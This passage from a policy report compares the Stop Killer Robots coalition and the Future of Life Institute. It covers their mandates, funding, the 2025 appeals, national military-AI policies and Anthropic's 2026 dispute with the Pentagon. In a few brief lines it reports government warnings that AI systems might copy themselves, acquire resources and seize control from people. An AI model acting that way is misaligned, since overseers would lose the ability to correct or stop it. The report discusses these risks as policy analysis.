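In 2025 Stop Killer Robots, which had worked only on autonomous weapons, extended its mandate to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, "the automation of harm by armed actors". Van Rooijen, who became executive director that January, explained in the annual report that these technologies were already contributing to significant harm to civilians. A mandate limited to weapons that choose their own targets would have given the campaign little basis for addressing software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

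The coalition's new idea is a "pipeline of harm", in which the weapon is only the last stage. For example, a phone company might record where its customers go each day. A security service might then acquire the records without asking the customers, a program might score each customer for suspicious habits, and an air force's targeting software might use the scores. Most of the decisions that put a particular person in danger would be made months before a drone takes off. A treaty that covered only the drone would leave the earlier stages unregulated.

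Stop Killer Robots wants to "break down silos" between civilian and military AI, a division the UN wrote into the mandates of its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue. The coalition is one of the few organisations trying to work on both, though it doesn't claim to be the expert on every stage.

The change moves the coalition mainly towards civil rights groups. Amnesty and Privacy International routinely work on consent to data collection, biometric surveillance and predictive tools, and the speakers at the coalition's 2025 events reflect the shift. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and the ICRC supplied speakers for its event at the New York consultations in May, and Privacy International joined a panel it held with Austria in October. FLI had no speaker at either event. The coalition's new mission statement also covers any use of force, and its vision extends to policing and border control,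 where human rights law matters more than the law of war.

It has also moved closer in one respect to people who worry about catastrophic risk, without adopting their arguments. If harm begins upstream, campaigners also have to deal with the companies that build AI, and FLI has been lobbying those companies and their regulators for years. Still, someone following the pipeline would ask whose data trained a targeting model and whether those people agreed, while FLI would ask whether the company could shut the model down. A developer could meet either demand without meeting the other, for example by keeping full control of a model trained on stolen records.

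The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been widening its scope in a similar direction. In 2020 Jones listed "supporting and enhancing human decision making" among the acceptable and beneficial military uses of AI, on the assumption that a person stayed in control. FLI's guide for diplomats now has a broader title, *A Diplomat's Guide to Military AI*, and covers military applications in general. Reports from Gaza and Iran of people approving targets suggested by software are a likely reason both organisations widened their scope, although each could have done so without the other's example.

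A campaign that widens its scope risks diverting effort from its main goal, even when the new work has nothing to do with extinction. Stop Killer Robots insists that a treaty on autonomous weapons remains its primary objective. But in 2025 it also launched an appeal to investors with the Italian fund manager Etica Funds and continued its work with parliaments, religious leaders and young people. In February 2026 it sent campaigners to a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, where Stop Killer Robots (2026) demanded laws in place of "unenforceable guidelines". The coalition hopes these activities will build pressure for a treaty, and they may, but they also occupy campaigners who could have been lobbying foreign ministries about the rolling text. If the treaty campaign has lost effort to another subject since 2025, personal data and decision-support software are at least as likely to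 be the cause as superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did something similar in civilian policy. In 2024 it launched a campaign against deepfakes with partners including the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group. FLI credits the campaign with helping its work for SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. The victims' advocates also benefited, because they gained a well-funded ally on liability for deepfakes. Critics could still say that FLI used victims of fake pornography to promote a bill about something else.

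### The two statements of 2025

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 tested how much support concern about advanced AI could gather from other movements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September, as world leaders met at the UN. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised it. At the launch, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed its request that governments agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits that AI must never cross.

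The text combines harms from both framings: engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, threats to international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. It also warns that people will find it increasingly difficult to exert "meaningful human control", meaning control over advanced AI systems rather than over the use of force. Autonomous weapons appear only in the organisers' accompanying explanation. Its examples of possible red lines include bans on killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability, on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and on systems that copy themselves.

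That placement matters because signatories endorsed the appeal, not each example. They also want every provider of advanced AI to be accountable to shared thresholds, but a commander who sends a cheap drone with a simple recognition program into a town uses nothing those providers sell. Only the example about weapons would cover that attack.

FLI published the second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, a month later. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement mentions the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction. It makes no demand about weapons, although FLI had worked on them for ten years. A short text is easier to sign, and this one drew signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's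 former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A clause on autonomous weapons might have deterred some of the former officers and security officials who signed.

The best-known signatories with a humanitarian background signed as individuals. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, supported both appeals. Juan Manuel Santos, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for ending Colombia's civil war, supported the Red Lines call and spoke at the weapons forum in New York a year later. Both belong to The Elders, which has partnered with FLI since 2024 and published a letter with it that year on AI, the climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. These connections are lasting, but they involve a handful of eminent people whose signatures don't commit organizations such as the ICRC or Amnesty.

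Support between the campaigns has run mostly one way, from FLI to Stop Killer Robots. FLI asks governments to ban weapons that target people, which is the coalition's central demand. Neither the coalition's mission statement nor its August 2026 recommendations to states asks for limits on developing advanced AI. FLI's support may be partly self-interested, because a ban on drones that hunt people also serves its own aim of preventing mass killing. The coalition needs the votes of governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI, and a demand to halt superintelligence would give some of them a new reason to oppose a ban on these weapons.

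## Funding and membership records

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has supported the weapons campaigners with money as well as lobbying. In 2015 it awarded $136,918 to Heather Roff of the University of Denver for a project with Article 36 on meaningful human control, the weapons campaigners' central demand. The grant is the clearest case in which a group worried about human extinction has paid for humanitarian work on weapons.

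According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, the project would bring together computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats to work out what human control over a weapon is and what makes it meaningful. Roff also planned a free public dataset of semi-autonomous weapons that armies already had or were developing. It would show which functions weapons already performed on their own and how people controlled those functions, so that diplomats could base their arguments on real weapons.

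Article 36's job was to take the results to governments, and it wrote in 2015 that the work would feed into states' discussions of autonomous weapons at the CCW. Both accounts describe only what the partners planned, so they don't show whether the project changed any government's position. The idea also didn't depend on FLI, since Article 36 reports that it was already a key feature of states' statements at the CCW's expert meeting in April 2015, before FLI announced the grant.

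The money came from donors who wanted AI research in general to be safer. Elon Musk had given $10 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists the Open Philanthropy Project as a second funder. The programme planned to award $7 million to 37 teams, and Roff's share was about 2%. AlgorithmWatch later criticised Open Philanthropy for placing a fellow in a senator's office, but here it helped fund a programme that supported a disarmament project. Unless Roff and Article 36 could have raised the same sum elsewhere, the humanitarian side gained money from the catastrophic-risk side rather than being crowded out by it.

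### Two sets of accounts

Ten years later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was by far the richer organisation. The figures below come from its *Financial Statements* and the 2025 annual report of Stop Killer Robots.

| | Stop Killer Robots | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August to December 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Currency | Swiss francs | US dollars |
| Income | 1.20 million | 45.39 million |
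| Spending | 0.48 million | 46.19 million, of which 26.72 million was grants to other charities |
| Main source of money | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation | Lightcone Foundation |
| Who checked the figures | RSM, which does the campaign's accounting, prepared them | An independent auditor audited them |

FLI's income was nearly 38 times as large, but that ratio means little. The campaign's figures cover five months at most, because it began operating as an independent Swiss association in August. Before then, Mines Action Canada, one of its members, managed its money, and the statement leaves out what Mines Action Canada received and spent for the campaign. The campaign also ended the year with 61% of its income unspent, so some of that income may have been meant for 2026.

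The totals cover different things too. The $26.7 million that FLI gave away will appear again as income in other charities' accounts. The other $19.5 million paid for all of FLI's own work, and the accounts don't separate spending on autonomous weapons from spending on superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots works on a much narrower subject, but its accounts cover only the central campaign, so if Human Rights Watch pays a lawyer to work on autonomous weapons, the cost appears in Human Rights Watch's accounts instead.

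Monthly spending is a slightly fairer comparison. FLI spent about $1.6 million a month, excluding its grants, while Stop Killer Robots spent just under 100,000 francs. At any recent exchange rate, FLI spent more than ten times as much.

A gap in resources isn't evidence of crowding out, and FLI's accounts give a reason to doubt that it took the campaign's donors. FLI did no fundraising in 2025. It received 99% of its revenue from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, so it wasn't competing for donors in the usual sense. The foundation could have given some of its $45.2 million to a weapons campaign instead, but the accounts contain no sign that it planned to.

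### The missing years

Stop Killer Robots also relies heavily on one source, the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, but the original donors are harder to identify because the foundation is an umbrella body that passes on other people's gifts. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) attributes most of that year's funding to an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva who gave through the foundation. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* also lists the City and the Canton of Geneva as donors. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone who gives through the foundation also gives to AI safety, or has moved money from one cause to the other.

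To find out whether the extinction debate cost the campaign money, a researcher would compare its income before and after 2023. Figures exist for the earlier period. In the year to March 2021, the campaign's revenue was 1.16 million (the currency is not given in the table), 16% less than the year before, and 97% of it came from foundations. The drop came during the pandemic and two years before the extinction statement, so the campaign's income can clearly fall for other reasons.

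Stop Killer Robots published its *2023 Annual Report* and *2024 Annual Report* before the audited accounts were ready, and promised to publish the accounts later. The reports therefore lack audited figures for April 2023 to March 2025, when a loss of donors to the newer cause would have been easiest to see.

The remaining figures are mixed. The campaign took in more in the last five months of 2025 than in the whole year to March 2021, although some of that money may have been a balance handed over by Mines Action Canada. But the campaign may be passing less to its members. It spent about 429,000 on national and thematic programmes in the year to March 2021, whereas Stop Killer Robots reports small grants of $232,280 for the ten months to March 2025. The two categories may not match exactly, and a campaign can reduce its grants because it prefers to hire staff.

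Finland's Committee of 100, one of the members in the small grants programme, published research on the effects of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The campaign therefore sometimes funds work on dangers larger than unlawful strikes.

### Who pays for work on weapons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Its recommendations, published since 2019, include grants to many of the best-known organisations working on extinction risk from AI. None of the recommendations mentions autonomous weapons or humanitarian law, and none is for a grant to Stop Killer Robots or Article 36.

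The Fund has supported a few organisations concerned with rights and present harms:

| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| JUSTICE, a British law reform charity | 2024 | $258,000 |
| AI Forensics, which investigates online platforms | 2023 | $178,000 |
| European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | 2026 | $142,000 |
| ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing | 2024 | $75,000 |
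| Foxglove, a British legal group | 2024 | $5,000 |

These grants total $658,000, less than half of what the Fund recommended for the protest group PauseAI Global in 2026 alone. They are still evidence that donors worried about human extinction don't fund only their own side. A donor who saw FAccT's researchers purely as rivals would have had little reason to pay for their conference.

In most entries in the list, the only stated purpose is "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. FLI received recommendations for $640,000 in general support in 2019 and 2020, while it was collecting signatures for its pledge against autonomous weapons. Some of that money may have paid for the weapons campaign, even though the list contains no mention of weapons.

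FLI's recent grants have mostly gone to subjects other than autonomous weapons and the law of war. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight awards, for purposes such as films about AI safety, a religious initiative in Utah and research on families, and none of the descriptions mentions either subject. The largest award with a published amount is $1.95 million in general support for a body that works on both safety and ethics, according to the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). That may help to reconcile AI safety researchers with critics of biased algorithms, two camps that often quarrel, but it doesn't obviously help negotiators in Geneva.

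The Future of Life Institute's *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) lists a $350,000 grant that may be an exception, but doesn't describe the project. The recipient's name suggests work related to war, which isn't enough to count the grant as weapons work. FLI also does much of its weapons work itself, including its guide for diplomats and the forum in New York, so a list of its grants understates its contribution.

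A foundation's rights programme can pay for work on military AI, though one documented example is small. The Packard Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* records $150,000 in 2026 for an initiative that brings leaders together to discuss the ethics of AI in war and surveillance. The foundation files the grant under democracy, rights and governance. The stated subject is ethics, not law, and the money goes to a foreign policy institute instead of a campaign.

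Lex International, Beatrice Fihn's advocacy group, appears neither in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list nor among FLI's highlighted grants, so those lists don't show who funds it.

### Members and signatories

Stop Killer Robots had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, up from 174 in 66 countries in March 2021. Membership grew by about a tenth in 2025 alone, whereas we would expect it to have stalled after 2023 if worry about extinction had drawn organisations away from the weapons campaign. But joining is free, so an organisation could stay on the list for years after its staff had moved on to other work.

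The coalition's rules also limit what the list can show about overlap. Under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021), non-governmental organisations can join if they commit to working for a treaty. Universities can become academic partners, but think tanks, companies and individuals can only endorse the campaign's demand. A think tank that studies loss of control could therefore fully support the proposed treaty and still be ineligible for membership.

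FLI could presumably apply to join Stop Killer Robots, since it is a non-profit that already campaigns for a treaty. It doesn't appear in a version of Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* from when the coalition had "more than 250" members. But that version also omits Article 36 and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which both help to run the coalition, so FLI's absence doesn't show that it isn't a member.

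The steering committee is better evidence, because its members set the coalition's strategy. The 2025 annual report lists nine member organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada. The campaign's website lists twelve, adding Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. None of the twelve works mainly on extinction or loss of control over advanced AI. Privacy International's membership is consistent with the coalition's recent interest in the personal data used for targeting.

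The coalition members with the most experience of arguing about catastrophe come from the nuclear field. They include Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Pugwash Conferences. Pugwash grew out of Einstein and Russell's warning about human extinction and had a seat on the steering committee in 2021. The coalition has therefore long included people who worry about the end of civilisation, though their concern was nuclear war.

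Article 36, the New Zealand campaign against killer robots and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines belong to the coalition and also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. The member list doesn't show this overlap.

The extreme-risk groups are connected more by donors than by a common membership. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI Global, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, among many others. FLI was one of the Fund's donors in 2023. If Tallinn lost interest in AI, many of these groups would lose money at the same time. The weapons coalition's members raise most of their money separately, so the coalition depends less on any one person, although its central office relies on the donors behind one Swiss foundation.

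### What a diversion of money would look like

To document crowding out, researchers would need to find a funder that moved money from one field to the other and show why it did so. Suppose a foundation gave a weapons campaign $300,000 a year until 2023, then stopped and began giving the same amount to research on loss of control. The matching sums would suggest crowding out, but the campaign would have lost the money anyway if the foundation had already decided to leave disarmament. Board minutes or a letter to the campaign could show why the foundation stopped.

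The public records of these funders and campaigns show no such case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended no grants specifically for weapons or humanitarian law since its list began in 2019, so it had none to cut. FLI funded Article 36's project in 2015 and later gave most of its highlighted grants to other subjects, which could look like a diversion, but it also expanded its own work on weapons in 2024. Readers would need accounts of FLI's spending by subject to tell whether its total spending on weapons work rose or fell.

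The humanitarian side's donors are harder to rule out, because the most important ones are anonymous and the campaign's accounts for the crucial years are missing. Donors who cared about civilians in war might well have moved their money to another disarmament campaign instead. Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report 2023 to 2025* describes the organization's leading roles in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions as well as killer robots.

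Competition for staff would be even harder to detect in the accounts. FLI's highlighted grants for 2025 include one to the Talos Fellowship, which offers employment to people starting careers in European AI policy. Stop Killer Robots has a Youth Network of 210 students, volunteers and young professionals. A law graduate who cared equally about drones and superintelligence might take the paid position, even though no donor had moved money between the two fields. The coalition can still recruit experienced people from its own field, since its executive director came from the ICRC and its head of policy from Article 36. Tracing where former campaigners and Youth Network members went to work would show whether many had left for AI safety.

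## National policy documents

Governments rarely publish how their officials divide their time, but they publish their policies, and anyone can compare a policy with the one it replaced. If a government had adopted the catastrophic-risk framing at the expense of humanitarian law, its rules on military AI should have weakened afterwards. Six governments offer a useful range of cases: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, India, the European Union, and Austria, an EU member that has led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

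### What governments signed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The 28 included Britain, the United States, China and India, while Austria took part only as a member of the EU. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories therefore followed the catastrophic-risk framing in describing the harm and who is responsible, but they proposed mild remedies, namely tests and shared research, not limits on development.

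The declaration also lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as matters to address, so critics who thought the summit focused too much on extinction had a better case against its agenda than against this text. The declaration doesn't mention autonomous weapons or armed conflict.

Also on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 30 other countries had joined a US declaration on the military use of AI, which the State Department had drafted. It calls on states to use military AI consistently with IHL. The declaration isn't binding and uses the "responsible" vocabulary that Human Rights Watch distrusts, so it did little to protect anyone. But the United States endorsed a warning about catastrophe and promoted a humanitarian text on the same day, so it evidently didn't feel it had to choose between the two concerns.

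### Britain's two ministries

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its position in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, and turned it into detailed instructions in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes both. In the policy paper, the ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", while the instructions require "appropriate human oversight". The two documents serve different purposes, and commanders must follow both, although the wording of the instructions sounds weaker. The instructions came a year after the Bletchley summit, so the summit didn't stop the ministry from working on human control of weapons.

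Another ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the institute that tests advanced models. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or commit crimes. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

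When it changed its name, the institute therefore dropped discriminatory algorithms from its agenda. The new name also gives somewhat less prominence to loss of control, since "security" suggests a human enemy, but the institute has continued to fund research on alignment and control. Humanitarian lawyers did not lose a place on the agenda, because the institute had never covered the law of war. The institute also agreed to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which gives officials from the two ministries a reason to talk to each other, though their shared subject is threats to Britain.

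### The EU's exclusion of military AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of member states and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the context of lethal force.

Among the risks of the most capable models, the preamble also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the Bletchley Declaration. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can follow a July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to always assess four risks, including loss of control.

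The EU wrote the catastrophic-risk framing into its main AI law and left war out, but the framing did not cause the omission. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already excluded military systems for a separate legal reason. Legislators added the rules on the most capable models only after ChatGPT appeared.

Humanitarian language appears in a different EU law, the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. Under this regulation, the EU may not finance lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against people. This is the campaigners' own phrase. The rule doesn't stop member states from buying such weapons with their own money, and it allows the Fund to pay for defences against them.

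The two laws can leave gaps in the oversight of a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a company that sells one in Europe has to assess it for loss of control, even if an army also uses it. But the Act's enforcers would not examine how the army uses it to rank targets.

Austria's Foreign Ministry leads on autonomous weapons. Its main text is the chair's summary of the April 2024 Vienna conference, which calls on states to work urgently for rules that keep humans in control of force. Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, called this the "Oppenheimer moment" of our generation, using the atomic bomb, an image of catastrophe, to support a humanitarian demand. On advanced AI, Austria mostly applies the EU's AI Act. Its own AI strategy, which other ministries published in 2021, covers research, trustworthy technology and the economy. A small foreign ministry with few specialists may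 well prefer to lead on weapons and leave advanced AI to the EU. If work on weapons were crowding out work on advanced AI, this would be hard to detect, because ministries don't publish lists of the subjects they decide not to staff.

### China and India

China's most explicit text on loss of control is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. The committee warned that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Neither version regulates the Chinese army.

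China's arms control papers come from diplomats. In a 2021 position paper, the government said that weapons should remain under human control and that states should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control treated military AI, like outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs international rules.

An earlier Chinese paper for the CCW combines the two framings. In 2018 China listed five features of the weapons it would call unacceptable, and it repeated much the same list in 2022. The weapons are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Indiscriminate killing is a humanitarian concern, while the inability to stop a weapon and its unexpected learning are loss-of-control concerns. If a weapon must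 have all five features, as the wording suggests, each framing makes the proposed ban narrower, and an off switch would be enough to make a weapon acceptable even if it killed civilians indiscriminately. Campaigners who want a joint text could avoid this by seeking a ban on weapons that meet any one of its conditions.

India's policy documents mention both dangers without emphasizing either. The electronics and IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and the ministry saw no need for a separate AI law. The framework for evaluating trustworthy AI that the Indian armed forces received in October 2024 has five principles: reliability, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy. A weapon could satisfy the reliability principle by hitting whatever its operator chose, so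 reliability alone wouldn't protect civilians. Both documents are mainly about whether AI works and whether people can trust it.

### The American directive and the orders that followed

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is known as Directive 3000.09. Its best-known requirement is that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also approve a weapon again if its software, mission or set of targets changes substantially. Supervised systems that defend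 a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles are exempt from these approvals.

The directive fits both framings. It requires anyone who uses such a weapon to comply with the law of war, but its stated purpose is to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. A weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, or else stop or request instructions. The military must be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. These are precautions against losing control of a machine, on the scale of one weapon. The Pentagon wrote them before the extinction statement of May 2023, so the publicity that followed did not influence them.

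The directive also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Delegations in Geneva cut similar wording from the CCW's elements in September 2026. Human Rights Watch held the United States partly responsible for weakening that text. If American diplomats did oppose those words, they were probably objecting to an international commitment rather than to explainable weapons, which their own department already required.

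Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as it was in 2012, and for letting the United States keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as it followed existing law and the department's own processes. This description is fair, since the directive doesn't prohibit any autonomous weapon outright.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, went further than any other American text in combining the humanitarian law and catastrophic risk framings. It told the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for their ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, assist cyberattacks and behave maliciously on their own. An accompanying framework forbade agencies to remove humans from the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, or to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike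 without rigorous testing and accountable, trained staff.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text of its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains none of those provisions. It mentions civilians once, in a sentence about AI's benefits, which include "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and does not mention catastrophe. The administration promised a classified annex, which may contain more, and other agencies still test models for dangerous abilities. But the published text gives both humanitarian law and catastrophic risk less attention than the earlier memorandum did, and does not replace one with the other.

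The memorandum uses the word "control" in yet another sense. It requires AI that is "steerable, and controllable", defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and orders research on it. AI safety researchers would welcome these provisions. Its strictest clause on control, however, concerns suppliers and forbids any company to have "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. The ICRC wants people to control each strike, Bengio and colleagues want people to control the AI system, and the White House wants the chain of command, not the vendor, to control it. Denying the vendor control could conflict with safety, because the developer may be the first to notice that a model has a dangerous fault.

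Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and no replacement appears to be public. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect people if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. His opening sentence names American servicemembers, allies and partners as the people at risk. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, accuses the administration of supporting constitutional rights in words only in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Neither Gallego nor EPIC starts with the danger to foreign civilians or the risk of extinction.

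Across the six governments, the texts relate like this:

| Government | Main text on military AI | Main text on advanced AI | How the framings relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) and AI strategy (2026), defence department | AI Action Plan (2025) and NSPM-11 (2026), White House | Joined in 2024; both reduced in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Policy paper (2022) and instructions (2024), defence ministry | Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the institute's new remit (2025), science ministry | Kept in separate ministries |
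| China | Position papers (2018 to 2022), diplomats | Safety framework (2024, 2025), standards committee and internet regulator | Mostly separate; partly joined in arms control papers |
| India | Framework for trustworthy military AI (2024), defence ministry | Governance guidelines (2025), IT ministry | Separate; neither is prominent |
| Austria | Vienna chair's summary (2024), Foreign Ministry | EU AI Act and national strategy (2021), other ministries | Leads on one, leaves the other to the EU |
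| European Union | Defence Fund regulation (2021) | AI Act (2024), AI Office | Kept in separate laws |

No government in the table visibly dropped one framing after taking up the other. Governments usually keep the two separate because defence ministries write rules for armies and technology ministries write rules for companies.

### Security and competition

If something other than catastrophic risk has displaced humanitarian law in national policy documents, the obvious candidates are security and competition. In that case, documents from 2025 and 2026 should refer to speed, rivals and advantage where earlier ones referred to civilians or catastrophe.

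In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a month later, had "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan warned that powerful models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, and it recommended research on controlling AI, but it presented these as matters of national security.

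The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is blunter. According to Breaking Defense, it is a six-page document built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that the department wanted to become an "AI-first" fighting force and told staff to reimagine existing workflows instead of just adding AI to them. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Hegseth said, according to an official account published by Air University. He gave the department's AI office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for each project and required at least monthly reports after that. Officials tend to work towards what their superiors measure, which in this case was speed of deployment.

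In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the dangers of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" is a term from AI safety research, so Hegseth knew the catastrophic-risk argument, or at least its vocabulary, and rejected it in favour of the race. The speech is weak evidence for the charge that fear of advanced AI encourages racing, because Hegseth presented that fear as a reason others gave for slowing down.

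Two later texts show the same pattern. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memorandum of 30 November set the goal of making it operational by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale while "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy spends more to stop a drone than the drone costs. The mission as quoted contains nothing about law or human judgement, though the command would still be subject to Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon also has a Super Intelligence Office, whose mission is an "SI-First" military, according to a press release in Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Superintelligence is what people who fear extinction want to prevent. The office also supports Maven, the targeting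 platform that reportedly used Claude in Iran.

Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, and its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons, but its 2022 and 2024 texts on human control remained in place. The EU made AI a priority in its defence white paper of March 2025 and included loss of control in the code of practice for AI companies that July. China also strengthened its language on loss of control in 2025. India favoured innovation over restraint, but it had never put much emphasis on either humanitarian law or catastrophic risk.

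Security and competition therefore explain the American texts well, the British ones partly and the Chinese and European ones poorly. Even in the American case, it is hard to separate the effects of a new president from those of changes in the world. The competitive argument also isn't new. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, some American defence leaders have long said the country might have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did.

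### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 brought all three kinds of language into court. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on catastrophic risk, also supplied the military. Its Pentagon contract dated from 2024, and the company renewed it in 2025 with two exceptions, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*: customers could not use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The contract was worth $200 million, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

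In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. The rest of the sequence comes mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
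| 27 February | Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk |
| 3 to 6 March | Hegseth made the designation formal; the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days |
| Late March | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation |
| 27 August | Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally |
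| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they considered designations under different statutes, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains. According to MeriTalk, Lin found violations of free speech, due process and administrative law, but noted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked. Fortune (2026) reported Lin's view that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". The majority in Washington held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic replied that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic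 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Both courts ruled on the government's power to punish or exclude a supplier, and neither had to decide whether AI should be allowed to kill without human approval. The Pentagon also maintained that the dispute was not about such killing. According to Fox News, its officials said the uses Anthropic feared were already not permitted, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that they rejected any limits set by a private contractor. But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review, so Anthropic's clause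 would have ruled out something the department could otherwise have approved.

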